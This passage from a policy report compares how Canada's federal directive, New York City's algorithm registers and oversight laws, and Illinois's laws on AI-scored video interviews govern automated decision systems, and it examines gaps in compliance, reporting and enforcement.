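The directive requires an assessment only when a system helps make an administrative decision about someone and meets other conditions on its age, its use and the institution that runs it. The register's categories do not match those conditions. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate numbers of systems, which do not add up to 409 because the groups overlap.

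| Group in the register | Share | Approximate number | What follows under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In development | 44% | 180 | Publication is due only before launch |
| In production | 39% | 160 | An assessment is due if the other conditions apply |
| For government employees | 86.3% | 353 | Depends on whether staff use it in decisions about people |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% | 88 | More likely to affect decisions about people |
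| Data practices not specified | 24.4% | 100 | Impossible to tell from the entry |

Many entries clearly need no assessment, because using AI to translate a report or answer staff questions about a software fault does not decide anyone's rights. Other entries belong to institutions outside the directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency, which has a system for detecting fraudulent transactions.

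The high share of tools for government employees is weaker evidence than it seems, because an officer who decides on a benefit or a visa is also a government employee. Employment and Social Development Canada, for instance, has a tool that picks out "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The Government of Canada's scope guide specifically covers software that summarises client information for officers who determine eligibility. It also covers fuzzy matching, which finds similar but not identical records, when the results go to an officer. On that basis, both this tool and the border agency's Fuzzy Search look like the kind of system the directive covers, though either could still be exempt, for example if the department acquired it before April 2020 or if it counts as a national security system.

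The register can also understate the number of systems that need an assessment, because it lists AI, while the directive also covers simple rule-based software that replaces an official's judgement. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by fixed criteria could need an assessment and never appear in the register.

Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the systems in the federal register. They also cite a separate register of automated government tools, kept by the Starling Centre at Western University, in which only 4% of 303 tools (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment. Neither count directly measures compliance, since some of the tools may not need an assessment. In principle, the government could easily improve the federal count by stating whether the directive applies to each registered system and, if it does, linking to the assessment.

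### Problems the government's own review found

Officials had identified several weaknesses well before the register was published. Bitar and colleagues wrote the third review for consultations in 2022, and it presents their team's position, not official government policy.

The review found that the directive required a "meaningful explanation" of a decision without defining one. One department might give a person it refused a detailed account of how the system reached its result, while another might send a few general sentences. Departments kept asking the Secretariat what to do in individual cases. The review recommended borrowing from a 2017 French decree that lists what an explanation must contain. A Canadian explanation would cover the system's role in the decision, the data it used, the criteria it applied and the output it produced.

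Peer review had a similar problem, because the directive set no time for the review and did not require the department to publish anything about the result. An expert could have examined the system only after it was in use, or found a serious flaw that the public never learned about. The review of the directive proposed publishing a plain-language summary, because trade secrets and classified information would sometimes prevent full publication.

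The rule on publishing the assessment did not set a deadline either. Some departments published assessments after their systems were already running, so people were subject to those systems before they could read about the risks.

The directive applied to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, and some departments concluded that software with a smaller role was exempt. The Secretariat had meant to cover any system that could influence the decision, including one that only reads text from a client's documents. This misunderstanding could partly explain the low count in the early years.

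The 2023 amendments dealt with most of these points, but they cannot show whether departments now follow the rules. The register does not show this either, because it was not designed to check compliance.

### The case against the model and the reply

Critics of the Canadian model object mainly that departments check themselves and no outside auditor confirms the score. Das and colleagues argue that disclosure on these terms can give "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but have no better means of challenging it. They also found that departments interpreted and documented the central rules quite differently.

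One defence of the directive is that officials can correct it quickly because it is not a statute. The Secretariat has reviewed it four times, and the second review led to guidelines on how to interpret the rules. Three of the reviews led to amendments, and few legislatures could have revised a statute that often in six years.

The original directive called for a review every six months, but the first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalise. Bitar and colleagues reported that their team was almost always working on a review, which left less time to explain the directive to departments and help them apply it. The 2023 amendments followed their advice and changed the interval to two years.

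The critics have the stronger argument on compliance, and the Secretariat's own plans support it. The first topic in its 2024 consultation slides was monitoring, with the aim to "increase and verify departmental compliance". The slides proposed a pre-launch report signed by the responsible assistant deputy minister, which would give one official a reason to take care. The proposed yearly summary could provide the count that is now missing.

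### Sanctions and the 2026 deadline

No public record shows that the Treasury Board has penalised a department or an official for breaking the directive. Bitar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action. The Government of Canada's timeline of its work on AI, which runs to November 2025, lists none since then.

The government-wide compliance framework allows measures ranging from training and collaboration for minor breaches to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. The lack of sanctions could mean that breaches have been minor, that the Secretariat has resolved them informally, or that nobody has looked for them. The late assessments make the last two explanations more likely, since the Secretariat knew about those cases and responded by proposing a clearer rule.

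The most recent test of compliance was the deadline for existing systems to meet the 2025 amendments. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a consultancy's Button Newsletter, gives the deadline as 24 June 2026 for systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025. Unmodified software from before April 2020 remained exempt.

No public evidence shows whether departments met the deadline. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat updated its page on the assessment tool four weeks before the deadline without mentioning it. The portal lists what departments have published, but not which systems were due to comply, so a department that missed the deadline would look the same there as one with no systems that had to comply.

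## New York City's attempts to oversee its own algorithms

New York City has tried since 2017 to oversee the automated decision systems that its agencies use on residents. The City Council set up a task force in 2018, the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer in 2019, and a later law made agencies report their tools every year. In November 2025 the council voted for a permanent oversight office. Canada's directive imposed duties on each covered system from the start, whereas New York's early measures were mostly meant to find out which systems the city had. State auditors found in 2026 that the city still had no complete list.

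### The 2017 bill on source code

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, introduced a bill to open the city's algorithms to public inspection. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a history of the episode from New York University's AI Now Institute, Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about the results these systems produced.

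The bill covered any agency that used an algorithm to target services, impose penalties or police the city. It would have required the agency to publish the system's source code and let the public inspect and test the system. For software that follows fixed rules, the code would have shown how the agency reached a result. It would have revealed less about a machine-learning model, whose behaviour also depends on the data used to train it.

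Two weeks later, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyse complex DNA samples in thousands of criminal cases. Most members of the public who spoke at a council hearing that October supported the bill. City officials doubted that agencies could carry it out and warned that publishing code would make the systems less secure and help people game them.

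The council revised the bill several times that autumn. One draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in use, along with each system's purpose and the decisions it helped to make. It would also have required the city to explain how it would release technical information about each system, or why it could not. After further negotiation, the 7 December version dropped every disclosure duty and kept only a task force to study the subject. The council passed it four days later by 47 votes to none. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 that January.

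### A task force with no list of systems

Local Law 49 gave the task force 18 months to recommend procedures for the city's automated decision systems. The task force had to propose criteria for deciding which systems needed oversight, a way for people to get an explanation of a decision, and a way to test whether a system disproportionately affected groups defined by race, age, disability and other protected characteristics. It also had to propose a remedy for people harmed by a biased system and a way to publish enough information for the public to judge how each system worked. Finally, it had to address whether the city could archive its systems and their data.

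The task force could only make recommendations, which the city did not have to follow. The law did not require any disclosure that would interfere with police work, endanger the public or reveal a company's proprietary information. De Blasio appointed the members in May 2018. The final group had nine city officials, including all three chairs, and 11 outsiders, mostly from universities and advocacy groups.

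The task force's members disagreed from the first meetings about what they were studying. The law defined an automated decision system as any computerised algorithm that makes decisions or helps to make them. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) pointed out that, read literally, this covers a spreadsheet that an employee uses to add up a column. Some members wanted to keep the broad wording so that no relevant tool would escape review. Others thought it would distract from the systems the law was meant for and make any recommendation unworkable.

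The members spent most of the autumn and winter on this question and never agreed on another definition. In May 2019 the chairs announced a checklist for deciding whether a tool counted, and members disagreed about its contents at a public forum the same evening. The final report instead proposed ranking systems by priority, based on factors such as whether a system uses machine learning or personal information, how easy it is to explain, and how serious and lasting its effects are on a person's liberty or finances.

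Ranking systems in this way is sensible, but it requires a list of them. Jeff Thamkittikasem, the task force's chair and director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, told a council hearing in April 2019 that the city did not plan to produce one, either for the task force or for the public. The chairs also acknowledged that the group had not yet reviewed any system the city used, although its outside members had repeatedly asked to. One of those members testified that the task force could not fulfil its mandate without this information.

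The city could have provided at least a partial list. In March the city's comptroller had written to the chairs with questions about eight types of system that agencies were using. A week after the hearing, AI Now published a chart of known systems, drawn from press reports and public documents. The lack of examples probably made the argument over the definition harder to settle, since members had to debate which systems it should cover without looking at actual cases.

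### The official report and the shadow report

The task force published its report on 19 November 2019. It mainly recommended creating a central body within city government, which it called the "Organizational Structure". This body would write guidelines, help agencies apply them, and collect information about the highest-priority systems for publication where the law allowed. It would also run an online portal for questions and develop a method for detecting disproportionate effects.

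None of the recommendations names a system that the city used. The task force said it had sometimes reached consensus by choosing general wording over more specific proposals. Some members, for instance, wanted agencies to report detailed facts about each system, including why they used it and the results of any evaluation. Members also disagreed about whether the central body should have enforcement powers and which powers it could lawfully hold. The final text leaves out enforcement powers.

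Richardson's "shadow report", a parallel account by outside organisations, appeared on 4 December. She edited it for a coalition of civil rights groups and researchers. The contributors wrote it before the official report came out and did not review the official recommendations, so the two documents differ mainly over how the task force had worked. The critics had inside knowledge and a stake in the dispute. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-director, sat on the task force and endorsed the shadow report, and Albert Fox Cahn, an original member of the task force, contributed to it.

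One difference between the accounts is how they describe public involvement. The task force described a "robust public engagement process" with two public forums, six community sessions across the five boroughs, and more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. Richardson records that the first forum took place almost a year after the mayor appointed the members, and that the chairs ended its public comment period 30 minutes early. The task force's website never gave details of three community meetings that summer. Both accounts can be true, because the meetings took place but few residents could have known about some of them.

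The task force's report also contains the city's best defence of its approach. Some members warned that detailed recommendations would suggest more certainty than the group had, since it could not work out all their consequences. The report favours introducing rules in phases, so that agencies would not face many untested requirements at once. These are good reasons to be cautious about new duties, but weaker reasons for withholding a list of existing systems from the task force advising on them. Richardson notes that when the council dropped the disclosure duties, no official had said that such a list was beyond the task force's remit.

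### The algorithms officer, 2019–2022

On the day the report came out, de Blasio signed Executive Order 50, which created an "algorithms management and policy officer" in the Mayor's Office of Operations and required policies for the ethical use of algorithmic tools. The order was in effect for 25 months.

State auditors later examined what the order had achieved. According to *State comptroller* (2023), an article in the New York politics magazine *City & State*, they found that the city had set up a framework for agencies to report their tools but had not written policies on fair and responsible use or created a way to handle complaints. In 2020 agencies reported 23 tools to the city, which published only 16.

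Eric Adams, who became mayor in January 2022, abolished the officer's post that year and moved its responsibilities to a new Office of Technology and Innovation. The post had existed only by executive order, so ending it did not require a council vote.

### Local Law 35 and its yearly reports

The council returned to the idea of a list a week after the task force reported, when Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as chair of the technology committee, introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their automated systems every year. The bill became Local Law 35, which the city's own reports date to 2021 and other sources to 2022. It requires only disclosure, while the council's law on private employers' hiring tools also requires an independent bias audit.

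Guidance in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) breaks the legal definition into three conditions, and a tool must meet all of them:

- It uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis.
- It makes decisions about policies and how to implement them, or helps to make them.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

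These conditions exclude the spreadsheet that troubled the task force. They may also exclude simple scoring rules that have large effects, since a points system that an official wrote by hand might not count as the required kind of data analysis. Canada's directive can cover such a system.

The reports show steady growth, with the largest rise in the latest year.

| Year covered | Agencies reporting at least one tool | Tools reported |
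|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

For 2025, the health department reported 17 tools, the Mayor's Office 12, the technology office eight, the public schools seven, the Administration for Children's Services six and the police three. Of the 58 agencies the report covers, 39 reported no tools.

*AI and the City* (2026), from the urban policy journal Vital City, notes that New York is one of few cities to publish exactly which algorithms its agencies use. One of them is the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol, which the Administration for Children's Services has used in its investigations of suspected child abuse since May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the task force. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24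 months. The highest score among the children becomes the investigation's score. A quality assurance unit can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and it selects those with the highest scores.

A parent under investigation can learn from the entry that the model selects cases for extra review but does not decide which services a family receives, that investigators never see the score, and that the agency trained the model on about 815,000 records from closed investigations.

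But the entry gives no error rate and does not compare results for families of different races. It describes the input only as agency records of a family's past and current involvement with child welfare, such as earlier investigations and time in foster care. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* reports that the agency's risk tool has drawn criticism for using variables that correlate with socioeconomic status, such as neighbourhood and family size. The entry is too general to show whether the model uses those variables now.

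The rise from 55 tools to 86 is also hard to interpret, because agencies may have adopted more tools or reported more of the ones they already had. Each entry gives the date of first use, so a researcher could count the tools that were first reported several years after an agency began using them. That count would measure late reporting but would miss any tool that no agency has ever reported.

### What state auditors found in 2023

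Tom DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, published an audit in February 2023 of how the city governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The auditors studied the Administration for Children's Services, the police, the Department of Education and the Department of Buildings. They concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that each agency had developed its own methods.

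None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking what its tools were meant to do or what they did. Only the Administration for Children's Services kept detailed records, and it showed the auditors evidence that it had taken steps to address bias. The police relied on an evaluation of their face recognition tool by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests such software. The auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be.

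City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration. A spokesperson told City & State that combining the city's technology agencies into one office had put the city in a strong position to coordinate its approach to AI.

### How a tool stays off the list

A tool appears in the public register only if the agency knows about it, decides that it meets the definition and reports it, and the central office then agrees to publish it. The auditors found problems at every stage, so the central office cannot make the register complete just by improving its reporting forms.

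The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it used no AI tools, but it let approved inspectors use them when examining building facades. It did not think it was responsible for overseeing that use and kept no record of the tools, so it could not have reported them even if the city had asked. The Department of Education did not report Teach to One 360, software that uses AI to create personalised lesson plans for students. The Department of Probation did report its tools in 2020, but the city left them out of the published report and advised that they did not need to be disclosed.

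The central office knew about the Probation tools from the report it had received. It could not have learned about the lesson software or the inspectors' tools that way, because an agency that omits its only tool files the same report as an agency that has none. The auditors found the lesson software because they examined the department from outside. They looked closely at only four agencies, and one had an unreported tool.

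Buildings and Probation are among the 39 agencies that reported no tools for 2025. Those reports may be correct, since an inspector's software might not count as the agency's own tool, and Probation may have stopped using its systems or concluded that they do not meet the definition. The register does not include agencies' reasons for reporting no tools, so neither the public nor the central office can tell from it which explanation is right. Canada's federal register has a similar weakness.

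New York State had the same difficulty listing its own systems. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies publicly reported AI that could directly affect the public, which raised concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*).

Self-reporting has advantages. It costs little, agency staff know their own software best, and the number of tools in the city's register has almost tripled in three years. An overseer could check the reports against purchasing records to find software that agencies had bought but not declared. Purchasing records would not reveal tools like the abuse-prediction model that the Administration for Children's Services built itself and lists without a vendor. A thorough check would also need staff to visit agencies and ask how they make decisions, as the state auditors did in their sample.

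### The GUARD Act

In 2023 Adams's administration responded to the demand for common rules with an AI Action Plan that set 37 goals. By November 2025 the technology office said it had "addressed" 35 of them, but City & State could not determine how many it had completed. The office cited preliminary guidance on the use of AI, a panel of experts and public listening sessions as evidence of progress. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who then chaired the council's technology committee, dismissed the plan as "words on a page".

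On 25 November 2025 the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. According to the New York City Council, the package has three parts:

| Bill | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Introduction 199-A | Creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools and take corrective action |
| Introduction 926-A | Makes the office set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public |
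| Introduction 1024-A | Makes the office publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment |

According to the council's summary in *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office must assess the risks of a tool's intended use before an agency deploys it and report a summary of the results to the council and the mayor. It must also run a public platform for comments and questions about specific tools and set up a complaints procedure. The vote on the bill was 48 to none.

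The package revives much of what the city had discussed but not carried out. The task force had recommended a central body with a public portal in 2019, and Executive Order 50 had produced no complaint procedure. The power to take corrective action goes further than what the task force had agreed on. Unlike the algorithms officer, the new office was created by local law, so a mayor cannot abolish it by reorganising City Hall.

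At a council meeting in October, Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, had argued that the bills needed amending to be effective, because they did not specify what the standards should contain or set criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, asked whether reviews would be fast enough for agencies' needs and flexible enough to allow testing, especially of low-risk tools. Detailed audit criteria would address part of Maestro's criticism but make each review slower, adding to Farmer's concern.

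The office could still depend on agencies to report the tools they use, and a tool that an agency never submits for assessment would be missing from the list of assessed systems. Government Technology, a trade publication, describes the office's job as auditing and monitoring agencies' tools and investigating complaints, which would allow it to look for missing ones. But the council's summary does not include an express duty to search for them. Public complaints would help only with tools that residents already suspect.

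### The 2026 audit and the missing office

DiNapoli's office published a follow-up to its 2023 audit on 27 August 2026. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially carried out each of the audit's three recommendations, which were to adopt a unified AI framework, identify policy gaps and put effective governance rules in place. As of April, the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools, its procedures for ensuring data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use.

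City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports some progress, including new definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI, a citywide steering committee and the start of a process for assessing risk. But agencies took part in risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and the city still relied on them to report their own tools. DiNapoli said the city had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns about AI. After more than three years, the centralised technology office had not delivered the coordination City Hall had expected from it in 2023.

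The technology office replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to the record number of tools in its latest Local Law 35 report. The report shows that more agencies are disclosing tools, but the record count does not resolve the auditors' objection because it does not measure how many tools remain unreported.

The Office of Algorithmic Accountability should have existed by June 2026. Adams left office at the end of 2025, so creating it fell to the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. City Hall told City & State that summer that work on the office was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts for it. When the magazine reported on the follow-up audit, the city had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans.

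With six posts, the office would have about one person for every 14 tools in the 2025 register. Those six people would also have to look for tools missing from the register, write citywide standards, assess new systems before launch and handle complaints about agencies that serve more than eight million residents.

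## Illinois's law on AI-scored video interviews

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 1 January 2020, was the first US state law on AI in video job interviews. An employer must notify applicants that software may analyse their recorded interviews, explain how the software works and obtain their consent. The act applies to private employers, whose hiring records outsiders cannot normally see, while Canada's directive and New York City's reporting law cover a government's own systems. The state later required some employers to report the race of the applicants their software screened, but no employer filed a report in the first three years.

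### How software scored an interview

In an automated interview, an applicant records video answers to a few set questions from the employer, with no interviewer present. According to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, published shortly before the act took effect, the software analyses her choice of words, tone of voice and "microexpressions" (facial expressions lasting a fraction of a second). The employer and the vendor train the model on people who already do the job well, so her score depends partly on how closely she resembles them.

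HireVue, based in Utah, was one of the main vendors. *In re HireVue*, the privacy group EPIC's file on the company, reports that HireVue assessed candidates for more than 700 employers. HireVue claimed to measure traits including "cognitive ability", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". Facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score and language the rest. Candidates could not see their scores or the factors behind them.

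People in some cultures make less eye contact or smile less, and a model trained on an employer's current staff could score them lower for it. Employers replied that software was easier to check for bias than human interviewers. Delta Air Lines, which used HireVue to hire flight attendants, said it tested the software's recommendations for unequal effects and had seen a "remarkable improvement" in equal opportunity.

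In November 2019 EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue's methods were unfair and deceptive. HireVue stopped analysing faces in 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. According to RecruitingDaily's *HCM Talent Technology Roundup Jan 22, 2021* (2021), the company said that language-analysis software had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry.

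At the same time, HireVue published an outside audit that concluded its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the audit examined one representative use, hiring people early in their careers, and did not cover all of the company's algorithms. HireVue continued to analyse what candidates said, so the Illinois act still applied to employers that used those scores.

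### What the act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* applies to an employer that asks applicants for jobs based in Illinois to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. The employer must:

- notify each applicant before the interview that it may use AI to analyse the video and consider her fitness for the job
- explain beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses
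- obtain her consent before the interview, and not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented
- share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate her
- delete the video within 30 days if she asks, and instruct everyone who received a copy to delete it too, including backups

Suppose a Chicago hotel asks a woman applying to be a receptionist to record an interview. The hotel could plausibly meet the first two requirements by emailing her that it may use AI to assess her word choice and tone of voice, with a few sentences on how the software does this. She would not learn her score or how much weight the software gave to each characteristic. If the hotel rejected her, she might not even learn whether software played a part, because the hotel has to notify her only that it may use AI.

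An applicant's right to deletion covers the video, but the act does not mention the score or the data the software extracted. Deleting the video could also harm her later, because it would be evidence of how she had answered if she came to suspect discrimination. Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, had argued that employers should have to keep hiring data so that independent auditors could examine it, which conflicts with a right to erase it.

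### What the act leaves out

The act does not define artificial intelligence. In *Illinois House and Senate Pass Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, the law firm Alston & Bird wrote that software that scores tone of voice, facial expressions and word choice seemed to qualify, but it was less sure about software that only produces a transcript. An employer using a borderline product has to decide for itself whether it must notify applicants.

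The act also sets no penalty, names no agency to enforce it and does not expressly allow applicants to sue. Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools has similar gaps, but a defendant there, unlike a rejected job applicant, has a court case in which a lawyer can ask for the tool's records.

An applicant who refuses consent has no right to a different kind of interview. National Law Review's *Illinois Leads the Way on AI Regulation in the Workplace* (2019) noted that the employer does not have to consider her. Ajunwa supported the consent rule but warned that the employer's greater power weakens it. For someone who needs the job, agreeing to the software may be a condition of applying.

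### A first step or a way out

Jaime Andrade, a Democratic state representative from Chicago, learned about automated interviewing in a graduate data analytics class and introduced the bill in 2019. In the 27 March debate, recorded in the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2019), he described an unnamed hotel that had received 48,000 applications and automatically rejected 28,000 of them based on three-minute videos. He estimated that "hundreds and hundreds" of companies used such software and said that applicants had a right to know.

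Mary Flowers, another Chicago Democrat, thought the bill would make matters worse. If a company trained its software on its model employees and few of them were Black or Hispanic, she argued, the software would favour applicants who resembled those employees. Rejected applicants would struggle to sue, because the company could blame the software and deny any bias of its own. She told Andrade that the bill gave employers "a way out", because they could answer criticism by pointing out that they had given the required notice.

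Andrade replied that employers were already using the software without telling anyone and that nothing in his bill permitted racial discrimination. He called the bill "baby steps". He had proposed a second bill to stop employers from using data that indirectly reveals an applicant's race, but the legislature had held it back for a larger package.

Andrade and Flowers disagreed mainly about what a disclosure rule does without a stronger rule alongside it. Andrade was right about the law, since a duty to give notice does not legalise discrimination. But Flowers identified a practical problem, because an applicant who knows that software scored her still cannot tell whether it treats her group unfairly. The House passed the bill by 101 votes to 3, with 4 members voting present.

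The Senate then weakened the bill. The House version required written notice, an information sheet and written consent, but the Senate amendment in LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* removed the requirement that each be in writing. It also required employers to explain only the "general types" of characteristics the software uses, rather than the characteristics themselves. Maryland's 2020 law is stricter on consent, requiring a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview.

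The Illinois Chamber of Commerce obtained another change. Andrade's original bill required employers to delete every video within 30 days of the end of the hiring process, but the final act requires deletion only on request. Tyler Diers, a lobbyist for the chamber, told TechTarget that employers wanted to use the recordings to improve the software and that some candidates might want to apply again with the same video. The House accepted the Senate's changes by 115 votes to none. HireVue's chief executive supported the law.

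### The duty to report race data

*Public Act 102-0047*, an amendment in force since 1 January 2022, was meant to show whether the software was biased. It applies to employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants who got such an interview, those who did not, and those they hired. By 31 December each year, they must send the figures for the 12 months to 30 November to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity. By the following 1 July, the department must report to the governor and the legislature whether the data shows racial bias.

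The data would be useful for comparing pass rates by race if employers sent it. For example, an employer might report that its software passed 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30%) and 80 of 400 Black applicants (20%). The Black applicants' pass rate would be two-thirds of the white applicants' rate, below US employment regulators' four-fifths warning level. The amendment does not state how large a gap counts as bias, so the department would have to choose its own test.

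The word "solely" excludes many employers. If a recruiter looks at the scores before choosing whom to invite, the employer can argue that it does not rely solely on AI, as organisations have argued under Article 22 of the GDPR. An employer whose next round is a live video call also seems to be excluded, because the call is not an in-person interview. The duty covers race and ethnicity but not sex, age or disability, and the amendment added no penalty for failing to report.

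### Three years without a report

In a letter dated 27 June 2023, the department's director, Richards (2023), told the governor and legislators that no employer had reported data for the year to November 2022. A letter from Richards (2024) gave the same result for the year to November 2023, as did the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) for the year to November 2024. The department's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2026) followed in June 2026, but its catalogue entry describes the reporting duty without giving that year's result.

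The three empty reports could mean that the rule covers no employer, and some evidence supports this. In a lawsuit discussed below, a former HireVue executive declared that AI scoring was an optional extra that most customers did not buy, and that only one of the six plaintiffs had taken an interview that used it. Employers that did buy it may have kept a recruiter involved in each decision, partly to stay outside the rule. However, HireVue had an interest in playing down its use of the technology, and the declaration covers only one vendor.

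The reports could equally mean that employers who should have filed did not. An employer might not know about the duty, or might know that ignoring it has no consequences. If Andrade's hotel had been in Illinois and still rejecting applicants that way in 2022, it would have had to report. Some employers may also have interpreted "solely" in their own favour, which is hard to classify as compliance or a breach.

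The department cannot tell these explanations apart because the amendment gives it no list of employers that use the software and no express power to demand one. It receives data only from employers that decide the rule covers them. New York City's register of algorithms has a similar weakness, but it at least names the agencies that reported no tools, and an auditor can check them.

The legislature could reduce the uncertainty by requiring every employer that uses AI to analyse interviews to file a short yearly return, even if only to confirm that a person made the decisions. It could also require vendors to disclose which Illinois employers buy their scoring software. The department could then ask any buyer that had not filed a return to explain why.

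The reports record only that no data arrived, so they leave open whether the software is racially biased, which is what the legislature wanted to know.

### The biometric privacy law and the HireVue suit

Illinois already had a law that applicants could enforce themselves. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of a person's hand or face geometry. A company must get consent before it collects this data and must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys it. The act lets people sue for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the Illinois Supreme Court has held that they need not prove any actual injury.

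In early 2022 job applicants used the law against HireVue in a proposed class action, alleging that the company had captured their face geometry during online interviews without proper consent. HireVue replied that nine of the ten interviews in the complaint had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022).

HireVue also argued that the 2019 interview act barred the suit. Illinois courts apply the more specific of two conflicting statutes, and the company claimed that the law on AI-analysed interviews should apply instead of the general law on biometric data. This was close to what Flowers had feared, since a vendor was using the interview act, which has no penalty, to avoid damages under the biometric law.

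In *Deyerler v. HireVue* (2024), Judge Jeremy Daniel of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument, finding no sign that the legislature had meant the interview act to limit the right to sue over biometric data. The two laws set different rules on consent, retention and disclosure, but a company could have duties under both. Daniel also cited an earlier case in which a court let a suit continue against Brainshark over software that mapped the faces of sales staff in videos.

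The ruling dismissed part of the complaint and allowed the rest to proceed. Daniel refused to dismiss a later version of the complaint in November 2025, but the three remaining plaintiffs dropped the case two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The parties filed the dismissal jointly, before any court had decided whether HireVue broke the law.

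The suit still had more effect than the interview act's provisions, because it forced a vendor to defend itself in court for nearly four years and to describe how its product worked. But the biometric law protects people's data and does not require the software to be fair. An applicant could win damages over an unbiased tool that scanned her face without consent, but she would have no biometric claim against a biased tool that scored only a transcript of her answers. Vendors can move towards transcript-only scoring by dropping facial analysis.

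### The 2026 amendment to the Human Rights Act

Andrade was also the lead sponsor of House Bill 3773, which became law in August 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. An earlier version in LegiScan's *Bill Text* would have barred employers that use predictive data analytics from considering race, or a zip code as a stand-in for race, as a reason to reject an applicant. That version resembles the second bill Andrade had mentioned in the 2019 debate. The final law is broader and amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main law against discrimination.

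Under House Bill 3773, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not it meant to. The rule covers hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must give notice when they use AI for these purposes. Failing to give notice is itself a violation (Cardman, 2024, *Illinois puts up guardrails on AI in employment decisions*). The law defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to cover most software that infers a recommendation or prediction from data.

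The main change for an applicant is in the remedies available. She can file a charge with the Illinois Department of Human Rights. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, lists back pay, reinstatement, damages for emotional distress and legal fees among the possible awards. SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* adds that she can bring a civil suit in state court. Flowers had worried in 2019 that a company could escape liability by blaming its software, and a rule based on effects makes that defence much weaker.

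The interview act remains in force alongside the new law, so an employer that scores recorded interviews may have to comply with all three Illinois statutes.

| | Video interview act | Biometric privacy law | House Bill 3773 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2020; race reports from 2022 | 2008 | 2026 |
| Covers | AI analysis of recorded interviews | Face scans, voiceprints, fingerprints and similar data | AI used in any main employment decision |
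| Main duties | Notice, explanation, consent; race data if the employer relies solely on AI | Consent and a published retention policy | No discriminatory effect; notice |
| Who can act on a breach | Nobody named | The affected person, in court | State human rights bodies, or the affected person in court |
| Remedy | None stated | Damages | Back pay, reinstatement, damages, legal fees |

Unlike New York City's hiring law, House Bill 3773 does not require a bias audit. An applicant who suspects that software rejected her because of her race can file a charge, but the employer may never have measured whether its software passes different groups at different rates. The law firm Ogletree Deakins advises employers to consider audits anyway, because the results could help them defend a claim. An audit that finds a problem would also create evidence against the employer, which is presumably why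 the firm also suggests considering audits covered by legal privilege.

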